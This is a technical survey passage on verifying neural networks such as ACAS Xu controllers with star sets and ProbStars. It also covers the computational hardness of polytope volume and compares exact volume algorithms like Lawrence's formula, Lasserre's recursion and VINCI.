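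In the NNV tests, Tran and colleagues enumerated all the stars for property 3 on each of the 45 networks, which took about 23 minutes in total on four cores of a desktop computer. The smallest count was 88 stars, in 1.8 seconds, the median was 1,305, and the largest was 70,631, in just under seven minutes. All the networks have the same shape and the rule uses the same box, so the 800-fold spread must come from the trained weights, and no formula based only on the number of layers and neurons could predict it.

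These counts are far below the bounds, though the box for property 3 covers only part of the input space. Marzari and colleagues' exact enumeration, mentioned earlier in the discussion of sampling, took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Such a network has at most 529² = 279,841 regions, only about four times the number of stars that NNV listed in seven minutes. The long running time was therefore probably due more to that particular enumerator than to the number of linear regions.

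The choice of representation strongly affects running time. In the 2019 experiments, Tran and colleagues used exact methods on 90 cores to check property 3 on 11 networks. The star method took 6 to 44 seconds per network. An older polyhedron method took 4 to 46 minutes on ten of the networks and exceeded the one-hour limit on the other. The star method was also about 19 times faster on average than Reluplex, a well-known verifier, but much of that advantage comes from parallel computing, which Reluplex did not use. On one query, Reluplex took 653 seconds, while the star method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten.

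The same paper includes a rule that one network violates. Of the network's 421 stars, 60 reach the unsafe outputs, and once the stars were available, the program built the complete set of violating inputs in under a second. The violating share can differ from 60/421, or 14%, because the stars differ in size and violations may fill only a small part of a star. In the two-input example, two of the four stars contain violations, but the violating share is 9.4%.

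Image classifiers are much harder for exact methods. Tran and colleagues also searched for the largest disturbance to a 784-pixel image of a digit that leaves the network's label unchanged. The exact method finished on a network with 140 neurons but timed out after an hour on one with 250. Even with a complete list of regions, one would still have to compute the volumes of polytopes in 784 dimensions.

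When a network runs as a controller in a loop, the number of stars can also grow from one step to the next. NNV includes a cruise-control example in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration ten times per second. Each control step can split every star again, so the number of stars rises quickly over the 50-step simulation. The faster method avoids this growth by enclosing all the stars in one box after every step, which makes the result approximate.

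### From volumes to probabilities

These two star-set papers list the pieces but stop before step 7, so neither reports the volume of a violating set. Tran's group took that step in 2023 with the *ProbStar*, which adds a normal (Gaussian) distribution to a star's predicate variables. The slides *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) define the probability of a ProbStar as Pr(Cα ≤ d), the chance that the random predicate variables satisfy all the inequalities. The enumeration is the same as before, but step 7 adds probabilities instead of volumes.

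*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to ACAS Xu networks that violate a rule. On 16 cores, the full set of 90 queries took roughly 24 hours, and individual queries took from 5 seconds to 2 hours. The paper also tests ten million random inputs per network. The table shows three exact runs.

| Rule and network | Pieces | Violating pieces | Violation probability | Time | Violation rate in random inputs |
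|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, network 1-6 | 376,352 | 80,621 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 s | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Property 3, network 1-7 | 500 | 500 | 0.98657 | 7.5 s | 1 |
| Property 4, network 1-9 | 471 | 471 | 0.98924 | 7.2 s | 1 |

The input box cuts off the tails of the normal distribution, so it contains less than 100% of the probability. For network 1-7, the box contains 98.657%, exactly the figure in the table, so the network breaks property 3 on practically the whole box. The same holds for network 1-9 and property 4. Dividing by the probability of the box gives a violating share of 100% in both cases, which agrees with the random tests. The normal distribution gives some weight to every part of the box, so the violating share measured by ordinary volume must also be close to 100%.

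The result for property 2 is less convincing. If the violation probability were correct, ten million random inputs from the box should contain about 92 violations, but the reported rate corresponds to four. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, since the typical fluctuation is about ten. Either the random inputs came from a different distribution, or one of the calculations is wrong.

One possible source of error is the integration. "Exact" refers to the list of pieces, but the normal probability of a general polytope has no simple formula, so programs have to compute it numerically. The total for network 1-6 is a sum of 80,621 of these probabilities, averaging about 10⁻¹⁰ each, so a small bias repeated over many pieces could matter. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the safe reading is that this network violates property 2 on somewhere between one in a hundred thousand and one in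 a few million inputs.

StarV also has an approximate mode, which drops every intermediate piece whose probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the run on network 1-6 took 228 seconds and kept 4,874 output pieces. It bounded the violation probability between 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.054, so the upper bound is nearly 14,000 times the lower. The range is this wide because the discarded pieces, though individually improbable, together hold about 5% of the probability, far more than a rare violation does. On network 1-7, the reported upper bound was 0.98531, slightly below the exact result of 0.98657. A valid upper bound can't be lower than the exact value, so the last digits of these probabilities may be unreliable.

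The StarV paper (Tran et al.) reports that one cruise controller satisfies its rule with probability 0.9512, whether the simulation lasts 10 steps or 50. A second method found a positive safety margin throughout, meaning no violations. The remaining 4.88% is therefore probably the part of the distribution that lies outside the input box, rather than a failure rate.

### Which tools measure anything

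| Work | What the method produces | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Output polyhedra | Nothing; checks whether they meet the unsafe set |
| Zago and colleagues | Output polytopes, as vertices | Nothing; checks the rule |
| Tran and colleagues (NNV) | Stars, and the full set of violating inputs | Number of stars and running time |
| Tran and colleagues (StarV) | ProbStars | Probability under a truncated normal distribution |
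| Li and colleagues | Safe and unsafe parts of the input space | Guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output |

A program that computes the violating share could reuse most of NNV or StarV. It would take the predicate of each violating star, which is a list of inequalities in n variables, and pass it to a routine that computes the volume of one polytope. For ACAS Xu, this means computing tens of thousands of five-dimensional volumes in a hard case such as property 2, and a few hundred in an easy one.

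Most newer methods don't list every linear region. Li and colleagues use random samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, fit regression trees to divide the input space along it, and refine the parts that carry the most probability. Boetius and colleagues use branch and bound. Both methods aim to give a range for the probability of a violation, so they can stop before resolving every linear region.

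## Why exact volume is hard and deterministic approximation is limited

Once a program has listed the violating polytopes, it still has to compute their volumes. In the two-input example the pieces were triangles, so the school formula for area was enough. In many dimensions the problem is #P-hard. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing a polytope's exact volume is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, from either an H- or a V-representation. (The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, and computing it is a standard #P-hard problem.)

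Exact volume can be hard to compute even for a network with a single linear region. Suppose the network has no hidden neurons, its domain is the unit cube, and it breaks the rule when its output a·x exceeds b. The safe inputs are then the intersection of the cube with a half-space, and computing the exact volume of such an intersection is #P-hard.

### A formula for the cut cube

Let the weights a₁, …, aₙ all be positive. (If aᵢ is negative, replacing xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ makes it positive and only changes b.) Without the limits xᵢ ≤ 1, the inequalities x ≥ 0 and a·x ≤ b describe a simplex, the n-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. It has one corner at the origin and one at distance b/aᵢ along each axis, and its volume is bⁿ/(n! a₁⋯aₙ).

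This simplex may stick out of the cube. Its points with x₁ ≥ 1 form a smaller simplex of the same shape, with b − a₁ in place of b, so we subtract that volume, and do the same for every other coordinate. Points with two coordinates above 1 have now gone twice, so we add them back once, and so on. The result is

vol = 1/(n! a₁⋯aₙ) × Σ (−1)^|v| max(0, b − a·v)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over the 2ⁿ corners v of the cube and |v| is the number of ones in v. Lawrence (1989), in *Polytope Volume Computation*, derives the same formula from a more general method, which adds up one term per vertex of a polytope.

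For a = (1, 1) and b = 3/2, the corner (0, 0) contributes (3/2)² = 9/4, the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute −1/4 each, and (1, 1) contributes nothing because 3/2 − 2 is negative. The sum is 7/4, and dividing by 2! gives 7/8. This matches the area found directly, since the half-space removes a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8 from the unit square.

The number of terms doubles with every extra input, and when large terms with opposite signs cancel, rounding error can make the result useless. With 100 inputs, all weights equal to 1 and b = 50, the volume is 1/2 by symmetry. If we group the corners by |v|, the largest group contributes about 4 × 10¹⁵. Neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are 0.5 apart, so the rounding error can be as large as the answer.

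### Counting knapsack solutions with volumes

Each corner v corresponds to the subset of n items for which vᵢ = 1, and a·v is the subset's total weight. Counting the subsets that weigh at most b is the knapsack counting problem, which is #P-complete. A fast algorithm for exact volumes would solve this problem.

Let the weights and b be positive integers, and let F(t) be the alternating sum with b replaced by a threshold t. F(t) equals the volume at threshold t multiplied by n! a₁⋯aₙ. Every subset has an integer weight, so the same corners contribute for every t from b to b + 1. Each corner v contributes (t − a·v)ⁿ, with a plus sign if its subset has even size and a minus sign if it has odd size, so F(t) is a polynomial of degree at most n on this interval. The coefficient of tⁿ is a signed count, the number of even-size subsets that fit minus the number of odd-size subsets that fit. Computing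 the volume at n + 1 thresholds between b and b + 1 determines the polynomial, and with it the signed count.

Take the weights 1, 2 and 3 with b = 3. Five subsets fit: the empty one, the three single items, and the pair with weights 1 and 2. For t between 3 and 4, the terms for that pair and for the single item of weight 3 cancel, leaving

F(t) = t³ − (t − 1)³ − (t − 2)³ = −t³ + 9t² − 15t + 9.

The coefficient of t³ is −1, which matches two even subsets minus three odd ones.

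We can recover the ordinary count by adding a number M to every weight and raising the threshold from b to b + kM, where M is larger than both b and the sum of all the original weights. Every subset with fewer than k items then fits, no subset with more than k items does, and a subset of exactly k items fits when its original weight is at most b. Binomial coefficients give the smaller subsets' contribution to the signed count, and subtracting it leaves the number of k-item subsets that fit. In the example, M = 7 changes the weights to 8, 9 and 10.

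| k | Threshold | Signed count | Subsets of k items that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1 | 0 |

With the empty subset, the total is 5. In general, the procedure requires computing n(n + 1) exact volumes, and the new weights are only slightly longer than the old ones. A polynomial-time algorithm for the volume of a cut cube would therefore count knapsack solutions in polynomial time.

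### Small coefficients and lists of vertices

This argument depends on weights with many digits. When the weights are small integers, many corners share the same value of a·v, and a program can group their terms. For example, if a half-space cuts the cube of all 784-pixel images and its weights are integers from 0 to 255, a·v takes at most 199,921 different values. Grouping reduces the 2⁷⁸⁴ terms to at most that many, so an ordinary computer can evaluate the sum exactly.

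Small coefficients don't help in general once there are several half-spaces. Lawrence notes that Dyer and Frieze's hardness result holds even for *totally unimodular* matrices, in which every square submatrix, including each single entry, has determinant −1, 0 or 1. One example is the unit cube cut by inequalities of the form xᵢ ≤ xⱼ. The n! rankings of the coordinates divide the cube into n! simplices of equal volume, so the volume of the cut cube is the share of rankings that agree with the inequalities. With three coordinates and the inequalities x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₃, two of the six rankings agree and the volume is 1/3. Counting the rankings that agree with an arbitrary list of such inequalities is #P-complete.

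In 1989, Leonid Khachiyan proved that computing the volume of a polytope given by its vertices is #P-hard, even when the polytope is the convex hull of a *cross-polytope* and one extra point with non-negative integer coordinates. The 2n vertices of a cross-polytope are the points at distance 1 from the origin along each axis, in both directions, so it is a square for n = 2 and an octahedron for n = 3. The volume of the cross-polytope alone is 2ⁿ/n!. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (Ando and Kijima, 2018) discusses Khachiyan's result.

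Barvinok and Rudelson (2022), in *A Quick Estimate for the Volume of a Polyhedron*, point out that computing the exact volume of a polytope takes only polynomial time if the number of half-spaces, or of points, exceeds n by at most a fixed constant. The cut cube, with 2n + 1 inequalities, and Khachiyan's polytope, with 2n + 1 points, are outside this easy class. The pieces of a network's domain usually will be too, since even a box has 2n inequalities.

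### Exact answers with too many digits

If all the coefficients of a polytope are fractions, its volume is a fraction too. Dyer and Frieze asked whether the length of that fraction is always at most polynomial in the length of the input. Lawrence showed that it isn't, using the polytope with the 2n inequalities

yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ + y₁/2 + y₂/4 + … + yₙ/2ⁿ ≤ 1, for i = 1, …, n.

Its volume is a power of two divided by n!, multiplied by the sum of ±1/N over all integers N from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For n = 2, the sum is 1/4 − 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 and the area is 44/105. A prime between 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ divides only one denominator in the sum, so it can't cancel, and every such prime divides the denominator of the volume.

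There are 73,586 primes between 2²⁰ and 2²¹, so with 20 inputs the denominator of this polytope's volume has more than 1.47 million binary digits, even though the polytope has only 40 inequalities with short coefficients. Printing the exact fraction takes exponential time as n grows. A user is unlikely to want all those digits and could ask for the first ten instead. The knapsack problem is hard for a different reason, since for integer weights and an integer threshold the denominator of the volume is at most n! a₁⋯aₙ, which is short enough to write down.

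### Deterministic algorithms with a membership oracle

Approximation avoids the problem of long fractions, but a deterministic algorithm that has only a membership oracle can need exponentially many queries to get even a rough approximation. Elekes (1986), in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume*, proved such a limit using the fact that the convex hull of N points in an n-dimensional ball fills at most a fraction N/2ⁿ of the ball's volume.

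To prove this, let B be the unit ball around 0 and let p₁, …, p_N be points in it. For each pᵢ, take the ball whose diameter is the segment from 0 to pᵢ. Its radius is at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 1/2ⁿ that of B. A point x lies in this small ball exactly when x·pᵢ ≥ x·x. Suppose some x in the convex hull of the points lay in none of the small balls. Then x·pᵢ < x·x for every i. Since x is a weighted average of the points pᵢ, averaging these inequalities with the same weights gives x·x < x·x, which is impossible. The N small balls therefore cover the hull, so its volume is at most N/2ⁿ that of B.

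Suppose a deterministic algorithm makes N queries when run on B. Let K be the convex hull of the queried points that lie in B, plus 2n fixed points in B that keep K from being flat. Every queried point in B is also in K, and every queried point outside B is outside K. If we run the algorithm on K instead, the oracle therefore gives the same answer to the first query, so the algorithm makes the same second query, and so on to the end. The algorithm returns the same number for both bodies, although K fills at most (N + 2n)/2ⁿ of B. For n = 100 and a billion queries, the two volumes differ by a factor of at least 10²¹, so the estimate must be wrong by a factor of more than 10¹⁰ for one of them.

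Bárány and Füredi (1987), in *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, strengthened this result. They consider algorithms that return an upper and a lower bound on the volume, and prove that for every polynomial-time algorithm there is a convex body on which the ratio of the bounds is at least

(cn/log n)ⁿ,

where c doesn't depend on n. Part of the improvement comes from a sharper estimate of how little of the ball a convex hull can fill. They also use a second body, larger than the ball. Their oracle gives more than a yes or no: for each queried direction it reports where the line through the centre leaves the body on both sides, and the flat boundaries that touch the body there. The hull of the reported points fits all the answers, but so does the larger polytope between the touching boundaries. A valid lower bound can't exceed the volume of the hull, and a valid upper bound can't be below that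 of the outer polytope.

Using the geometric mean of the two as a single estimate would halve the exponent. Barvinok and Rudelson therefore state the limit for N queries as a factor of (cn/ln N)^(n/2), where c is another constant.

There is little room to improve these limits. Bárány and Füredi cite an algorithm by László Lovász whose upper and lower bounds on volume differ by a factor of at most nⁿ for bodies that are symmetric about their centre. Deterministic algorithms can do better with more computing time. According to Barvinok and Rudelson, some reach a factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ in time exponential in n.

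### Why random queries escape the argument

Building K requires knowing the algorithm's queries in advance. A randomized algorithm makes different queries on each run, so a body built from one run's queries is unlikely to fit the next run's. In the example with 100 dimensions, a uniformly random point of B lies in K with probability below 10⁻²¹, so a single random query almost certainly distinguishes the two bodies.

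Telling them apart is much easier than measuring K, since uniform points in B would almost never land in K. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan nevertheless found a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that gives an (ε, δ)-estimate of the volume of any convex body with a suitable oracle.

A program that draws its "random" numbers from a generator with a fixed seed is still deterministic, so the theorems apply and there is a body on which it fails. But that body depends on the program's exact queries, and there is no reason to expect a network's linear regions to resemble it.

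### Deterministic approximation from explicit inequalities

An H-representation contains more information than a membership oracle, because an algorithm that reads the inequalities can distinguish two different polytopes from the start. The oracle theorems therefore don't rule out a fast deterministic approximation for explicit polytopes, as Gamarnik and Smedira (2023) stress in *Computing the Volume of a Restricted Independent Set Polytope Deterministically*. Most complexity theorists expect one to exist, because they believe randomness never makes the difference between polynomial and exponential time. But Barvinok and Rudelson reported in 2022 that, for polytopes in general, the known polynomial-time deterministic algorithms guarantee no better approximation factor than those for arbitrary convex bodies.

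Barvinok and Rudelson's algorithm does better when a polytope has few inequalities relative to its dimension. The *slack* of an inequality is the amount by which a point satisfies it, bᵢ − aᵢ·x. A polytope with m inequalities has m slacks, but only n variables determine them, so the slacks satisfy k = m − n independent linear equations. (Their paper uses m for this number.) The algorithm finds the point where the product of the slacks is largest, which takes polynomial time, and puts the slacks at that point into a formula with two k × k determinants. The result is within a factor of γᵏ of the true volume, where γ is about 4.89 for large k.

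For a polytope with 1,000 dimensions and 1,010 inequalities, k is 10 and the factor is about 8 million. The guarantee can still be useful, because stretching the polytope by only 1.6% in every direction would change its volume by the same factor. For the small polytopes of an ACAS Xu network, it is useless. With five inputs and 15 inequalities, k is also 10, but in five dimensions a factor of 8 million corresponds to stretching the polytope 24-fold in every direction.

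Some polytopes with #P-hard exact volumes, including the cut cube, have deterministic algorithms that reach any relative error ε in polynomial time. The cut cube's volume is the probability that a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b when each xᵢ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Let Gᵢ(t) be the probability that the first i terms add up to at most t. Then Gᵢ(t) is the average of Gᵢ₋₁(t − aᵢs) over s from 0 to 1, so a program can add one variable at a time and approximate each function in turn. An algorithm of this kind by Ando and Kijima takes time proportional to n³/ε. For 784 inputs and an error of 1%, n³/ε is about 5 × 10¹⁰, which is feasible if the constant is moderate. Replacing every xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ turns the part of the cube above the cut into another cut cube, so the algorithm can also approximate a small violating share to within a relative error of 1%. Subtracting an approximate safe share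 from 1 would not guarantee this accuracy, because a 1% error in the safe share may exceed the whole violating share.

For Khachiyan's polytope, Ando and Kijima prove a running-time bound proportional to n¹⁰/ε⁶. They approximate the polytope by the union of a sequence of shrinking cross-polytopes that approach the extra point, and reduce the volume of this union to the volume of the overlap between the first two. Computing that overlap exactly is also #P-hard, so they approximate it. With five inputs and ε = 0.1, n¹⁰/ε⁶ is about 10¹³, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

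Gamarnik and Smedira study polytopes that come from graphs. Every node has a variable between 0 and 1 − α, and the variables at the two ends of every edge must add up to at most 1. For α ≥ 1/2 the edges have no effect and the polytope is a cube. For slightly smaller α, the algorithm replaces the continuous variables with a fine grid and counts the solutions node by node. They prove that the influence of distant nodes fades quickly, so the algorithm ignores those nodes. The running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning its exponent grows only like a logarithm of the number of nodes divided by ε.

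The range of α is very narrow. If no node has more than three neighbours, α must be above 0.488, so no variable can exceed 0.512. At that limit, a single edge cuts off only about 0.1% of the square that its two variables could fill without it. Gamarnik and Smedira call their algorithm the first of its kind, although the schemes for cut cubes are older and faster. They conjecture that distant variables have little influence on each other in every polytope, which could lead to a much more general deterministic method.

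### Hardness and small networks

#P-hardness concerns the worst case as the input grows, so it doesn't predict how long a given five-dimensional polytope will take. If the dimension is fixed, exact volume takes only polynomial time from either representation, as Kaibel and Pfetsch note in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, because a program can find all the vertices and cut the polytope into simplices. The oracle theorems are equally mild in low dimension. For n = 5, Elekes's bound N/2ⁿ reaches 1 after 32 queries and no longer restricts anything.

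For an ACAS Xu network, the number of pieces is therefore a greater concern than the difficulty of each one. StarV found 80,621 violating polytopes for property 2, but each had only five dimensions. The difficulty of each piece matters more as the number of inputs grows, since a polytope with m inequalities can have on the order of m² vertices in five dimensions and m¹⁰ in 20.

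## Computing the volume of one polytope exactly

Exact volume is #P-hard in general, but programs can still compute it in low dimensions. Most exact methods break the polytope down into simplices. A simplex with corners v₀, …, vₙ has volume

|det(v₁ − v₀, …, vₙ − v₀)| / n!,

so each one takes a single determinant.

*Triangulation* methods cut the polytope into simplices that don't overlap and add up their volumes. *Signed decomposition* methods use simplices that may overlap or stick out of the polytope, and subtract some of the volumes so that everything outside cancels.

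The better family depends on the polytope's shape. A *facet* is a flat side of dimension n − 1, such as one of a cube's six square faces. A polytope is *simple* if exactly n facets meet at every vertex, and *simplicial* if every facet is a simplex. The cube is simple and has far more vertices than facets. The cross-polytope is simplicial and has few vertices but 2ⁿ facets. The violating pieces of a trained network should usually be simple, because its weights rarely make more than n boundaries pass through one point.

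### Triangulation

The diagonal from (1/2, 1) to (1, 3/4) cuts the trapezoid of violating inputs in the two-input example into triangles with areas 1/32 and 1/16, so the trapezoid's area is 3/32. In higher dimensions, finding the cuts is the hard part.

A *boundary triangulation* divides each facet into simplices of dimension n − 1 and joins each of these to a point inside the polytope. A *Delaunay triangulation* raises every vertex x to the height x·x in one extra dimension, computes the convex hull of the raised points, and projects the hull's lower facets back down to form the simplices. Both methods start from the vertices.

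The Delaunay method can be unstable when many vertices lie on a common sphere, as those of a cube do. The raised points then lie in one hyperplane, so rounding errors can affect how the program splits them. Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes*, recalls that he and Büeler removed the method from their volume program VINCI before releasing it because the method was too unstable.

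The *Cohen–Hickey* method needs both the vertices and the facets. It picks a vertex v and divides the polytope into pyramids with tip v, one for each facet that doesn't contain v. The base of each pyramid is a polytope of one dimension less, so the method divides it the same way and continues until only simplices remain. It can find the facets of a face just by comparing lists of vertices.

VINCI also has a variant called HOT, which stores the volume of each face and reuses it. For a 14-dimensional cube, the plain recursion ends in 14! ≈ 87 billion simplices. But if the program always picks the corner nearest the origin, the recursion reaches only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different faces, and HOT can compute the volume of each one just once.

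All these methods suit polytopes with few vertices. For a cross-polytope, the pyramids from one vertex over the facets that don't contain it are simplices, so the Cohen–Hickey recursion stops after one step.

### Lawrence's formula

Lawrence's method computes one term per vertex of a simple polytope {x : Ax ≤ b}. The user first picks a vector c, often at random. At each vertex v, the program then

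1. takes the n inequalities that hold with equality at v and puts their coefficients into the rows of a square matrix A_v;
2. writes c as a combination of those rows, with coefficients γ₁, …, γₙ;
3. adds the term (c·v)ⁿ / (n! |det A_v| γ₁⋯γₙ).

The sum of the terms is the volume. If some γᵢ is zero, which happens when c is perpendicular to an edge, the program has to pick another c.

The trapezoid's inequalities are x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, −x₂ ≤ −3/4 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −3/2. With c = (1, 2), every determinant is 1 or −1, and the terms are as follows.

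| Vertex v | Boundaries through v | γ₁, γ₂ | c·v | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1) | x₂ = 1, x₁ + x₂ = 3/2 | 1, −1 | 5/2 | −3.125 |
| (3/4, 3/4) | x₂ = 3/4, x₁ + x₂ = 3/2 | −1, −1 | 9/4 | 2.53125 |
| (1, 3/4) | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3/4 | 1, −2 | 5/2 | −1.5625 |
| (1, 1) | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 2.25 |

They add up to 0.09375, or 3/32.

Each term is the signed volume of a simplex. *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities* (2015) describes the simplex as the cone from v to the hyperplane c·x = 0. For v = (1, 1), the lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 meet x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 at (1, −1/2) and (−2, 1). These points and v form a triangle of area 2.25, most of it outside the unit square. The input (0.9, 0.9) lies only in this triangle, so the sum counts it once. The input (0.2, 0.2), which doesn't break the rule, lies in all four triangles, two with a plus sign and two with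 a minus, so its contributions cancel.

The formula needs both the vertices and the inequalities. It works for cubes and other simple polytopes, but fails at a vertex where more than n facets meet, because A_v is then not square. The program Normaliz can handle such polytopes. It triangulates the cone spanned by the coefficient vectors of the inequalities, and each piece produces one signed simplex (Bruns 2021, *Polytope volume in Normaliz*). Normaliz therefore doesn't have to list the vertices, which saves memory when there are millions of them.

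### Cancellation

The absolute values of the four terms add up to 9.46875, which is 101 times the area. A relative error in the terms can therefore become about a hundred times larger in the sum. If we round each term to three significant digits, none changes by more than 0.2%, but the sum drops from 0.09375 to 0.09, an error of 4%.

A poor choice of c makes the cancellation worse. With c = (1, 1.001), which is almost perpendicular to the slanted side of the trapezoid, the first two terms are about −1,126.50 and 1,126.13. Moving the polytope first can reduce the cancellation. If we put the corner (1, 1) at the origin and keep c = (1, 2), the terms become −0.125, 0.28125, −0.0625 and 0, and the amplification falls from 101 to 5. Violating polytopes are often small compared with their distance from the origin, so this shift seems worth making every time.

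In higher dimensions, the terms can be enormous. According to Bruns, those for polytopes that arise in voting theory easily reach 10¹⁰⁰, while their sum may be around 10⁻⁶. Double-precision numbers have only about 16 significant digits, so rounding would lose the sum. For one polytope from elections with four candidates, VINCI's floating-point version of Lawrence's formula returned 9.3 × 10⁻⁸, but the correct volume was 1.26 × 10⁻²⁵. VINCI's HOT method, which adds pyramids instead of subtracting large simplices, gave the correct volume.

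Exact fractions avoid rounding errors but can grow very long. Bruns reports that adding the simplex volumes one after another can take 99% of the running time, or produce numerators and denominators that fill gigabytes. Normaliz therefore adds small groups of fractions and then combines the subtotals. It can also truncate each simplex volume to 100 decimal places. In an example with 6,572,904 simplices, truncation changes the total by less than 10⁻⁹³. The last stage took 13.9 seconds instead of 52.5.

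A program could use exact fractions for a network too. Floating-point weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so the violating polytopes have rational coefficients if the program also multiplies the layers out exactly. The coefficients would have many digits, however, since those for the sixth layer of an ACAS Xu network are sums of products of six weights.

### Lasserre's recursion

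Lasserre's method needs only the inequalities. It joins every facet Fᵢ to the origin to form a pyramid, and uses the fact that a pyramid's volume is its height times the volume of its base, divided by n:

vol P = (1/n) Σ (bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖) vol Fᵢ.

The factor bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖ is the signed distance from the origin to the hyperplane aᵢ·x = bᵢ. It is negative if the origin violates aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, and the formula then subtracts the volume of the pyramid that has facet i as its base and the origin as its apex.

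For the trapezoid, the sides on x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1 have distance 1 and lengths 1/2 and 1/4. The side on x₂ = 3/4 has distance −3/4 and length 1/4. The slanted side has distance −1.5/√2 and length √2/4. The area is therefore

(0.5 + 0.25 − 0.1875 − 0.375) / 2 = 0.09375.

The absolute values of these terms add up to only seven times the area, so the terms cancel much less here than in Lawrence's formula.

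To compute vol Fᵢ, the program turns the i-th inequality into an equation, solves it for one variable, and substitutes the result into the other inequalities. This leaves a polytope with n − 1 variables. The program applies the same formula to this polytope and repeats the process until one variable remains and the volume is the length of an interval. Each substitution changes the facet's volume by a known factor, which the program corrects for. Redundant inequalities only produce faces with zero volume, but processing them still takes time, so it helps to remove them first with linear programming.

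Many sequences of substitutions lead to the same lower-dimensional face, so VINCI stores the face volumes here too. How often it can reuse them depends on which variable it eliminates. In Enge's tests, always eliminating the variable with the largest coefficient, which is normally safer numerically, made the program recognise fewer repeated faces and raised the time for one ten-dimensional polytope from about 6 seconds to 29.

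Lasserre's method suits polytopes with few facets. In their survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) call it very efficient up to about ten dimensions, but warn that a few more may exhaust the memory.

### The VINCI comparison

In *Exact Volume Computation for Polytopes* (2000), Büeler, Enge and Fukuda tested all the algorithms they could find on polytopes with 8 to 15 dimensions. Enge repeated the tests in 2020 with the old code on a laptop. The table shows some of his times in seconds, with the 1997 times in brackets.

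| Polytope | Dimension | Facets | Vertices | Boundary triangulation | HOT | Lawrence | Lasserre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 9 | 18 | 512 | 180 (25,000) | 0.048 (4.0) | 0.0036 (0.3) | 0.0020 (0.3) |
| Cube | 14 | 28 | 16,384 | not feasible | 35 (3,300) | 0.15 (13) | 0.093 (10) |
| 25 random half-spaces | 10 | 25 | 7,724 | not feasible | 6.7 (390) | 0.15 (15) | 5.7 (600) |
| Metric polytope | 15 | 59 | 177 | 7,800 (1.1 million) | 0.15 (12) | not simple | 83 (6,900) |
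| Hull of 30 random points | 8 | 4,482 | 30 | 1.6 (170) | 0.034 (6.8) | not simple | not feasible |
| Cross-polytope | 9 | 512 | 18 | 0.010 (0.9) | 0.0011 (0.3) | not simple | 16 (2,700) |

The fastest method depends on the polytope's shape. On the nine-dimensional cube, Lasserre's method was 90,000 times faster than boundary triangulation, but on the nine-dimensional cross-polytope it was 1,600 times slower. Signed decomposition therefore suits simple polytopes, and triangulation suits simplicial ones. An online FAQ by Fukuda (2004) gives the opposite rule, but the measured times contradict it. HOT was the only method that finished on every polytope in the full comparison.

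Bruns gives similar advice for Normaliz. He recommends triangulation for polytopes with few vertices and signed decomposition for those with very few facets and many vertices. When the numbers of vertices and facets are similar, he suggests *descent in the face lattice*, a recursion over pyramids based on the same principle as HOT.

The times for HOT and Lawrence leave out the conversion from inequalities to vertices, which a network's pieces would require. For the polytope defined by 25 random half-spaces, the conversion took 3.7 seconds, so Lawrence's method took about 3.9 seconds in total and Lasserre's took 5.7. For a similar polytope defined by 20 half-spaces, Lawrence's method took 0.93 seconds in total and Lasserre's took 0.30. Lasserre's method is therefore a good choice when only inequalities are available and there aren't many more than 2n of them. Kaibel and Pfetsch note that a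 program can list all the vertices of a simple polytope in time polynomial in the combined length of the inequalities and the list, but when they wrote, it was not known whether this holds for every polytope.

### Current software and its limits

VINCI, last released in 2003, offers the widest choice of methods, but it works in floating-point arithmetic and relies on other programs to find the vertices. Qhull computes convex hulls and Delaunay triangulations, so it suits polytopes defined by their vertices. A FOSDEM tutorial on random sampling uses Qhull's volume for a three-dimensional cube as the exact reference value. Normaliz works with exact fractions and can start from either vertices or inequalities.

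LattE is best known for counting the points with whole-number coordinates in a polytope. Zhang, Ge and Ma put its limit for that task at about 16 dimensions, or 7 for hard random cases. Those limits don't apply to volumes, and De Loera and colleagues used LattE to compute a 23-dimensional volume for elections with four candidates.

For general polytopes defined by inequalities, exact methods are practical only up to about ten dimensions, according to *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (Ge, Ma and Zhang, 2014). In their tests, Lasserre's method took 5.1 seconds on a ten-dimensional polytope with 25 random facets, but 11 minutes on one with 30, for which they had to restrict the method's memory. Lawrence's formula took 0.14 seconds on the 30-facet polytope once the vertices were available. At around 15 dimensions, finding the vertices of a random polytope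 took so long that their own sampling program was faster.

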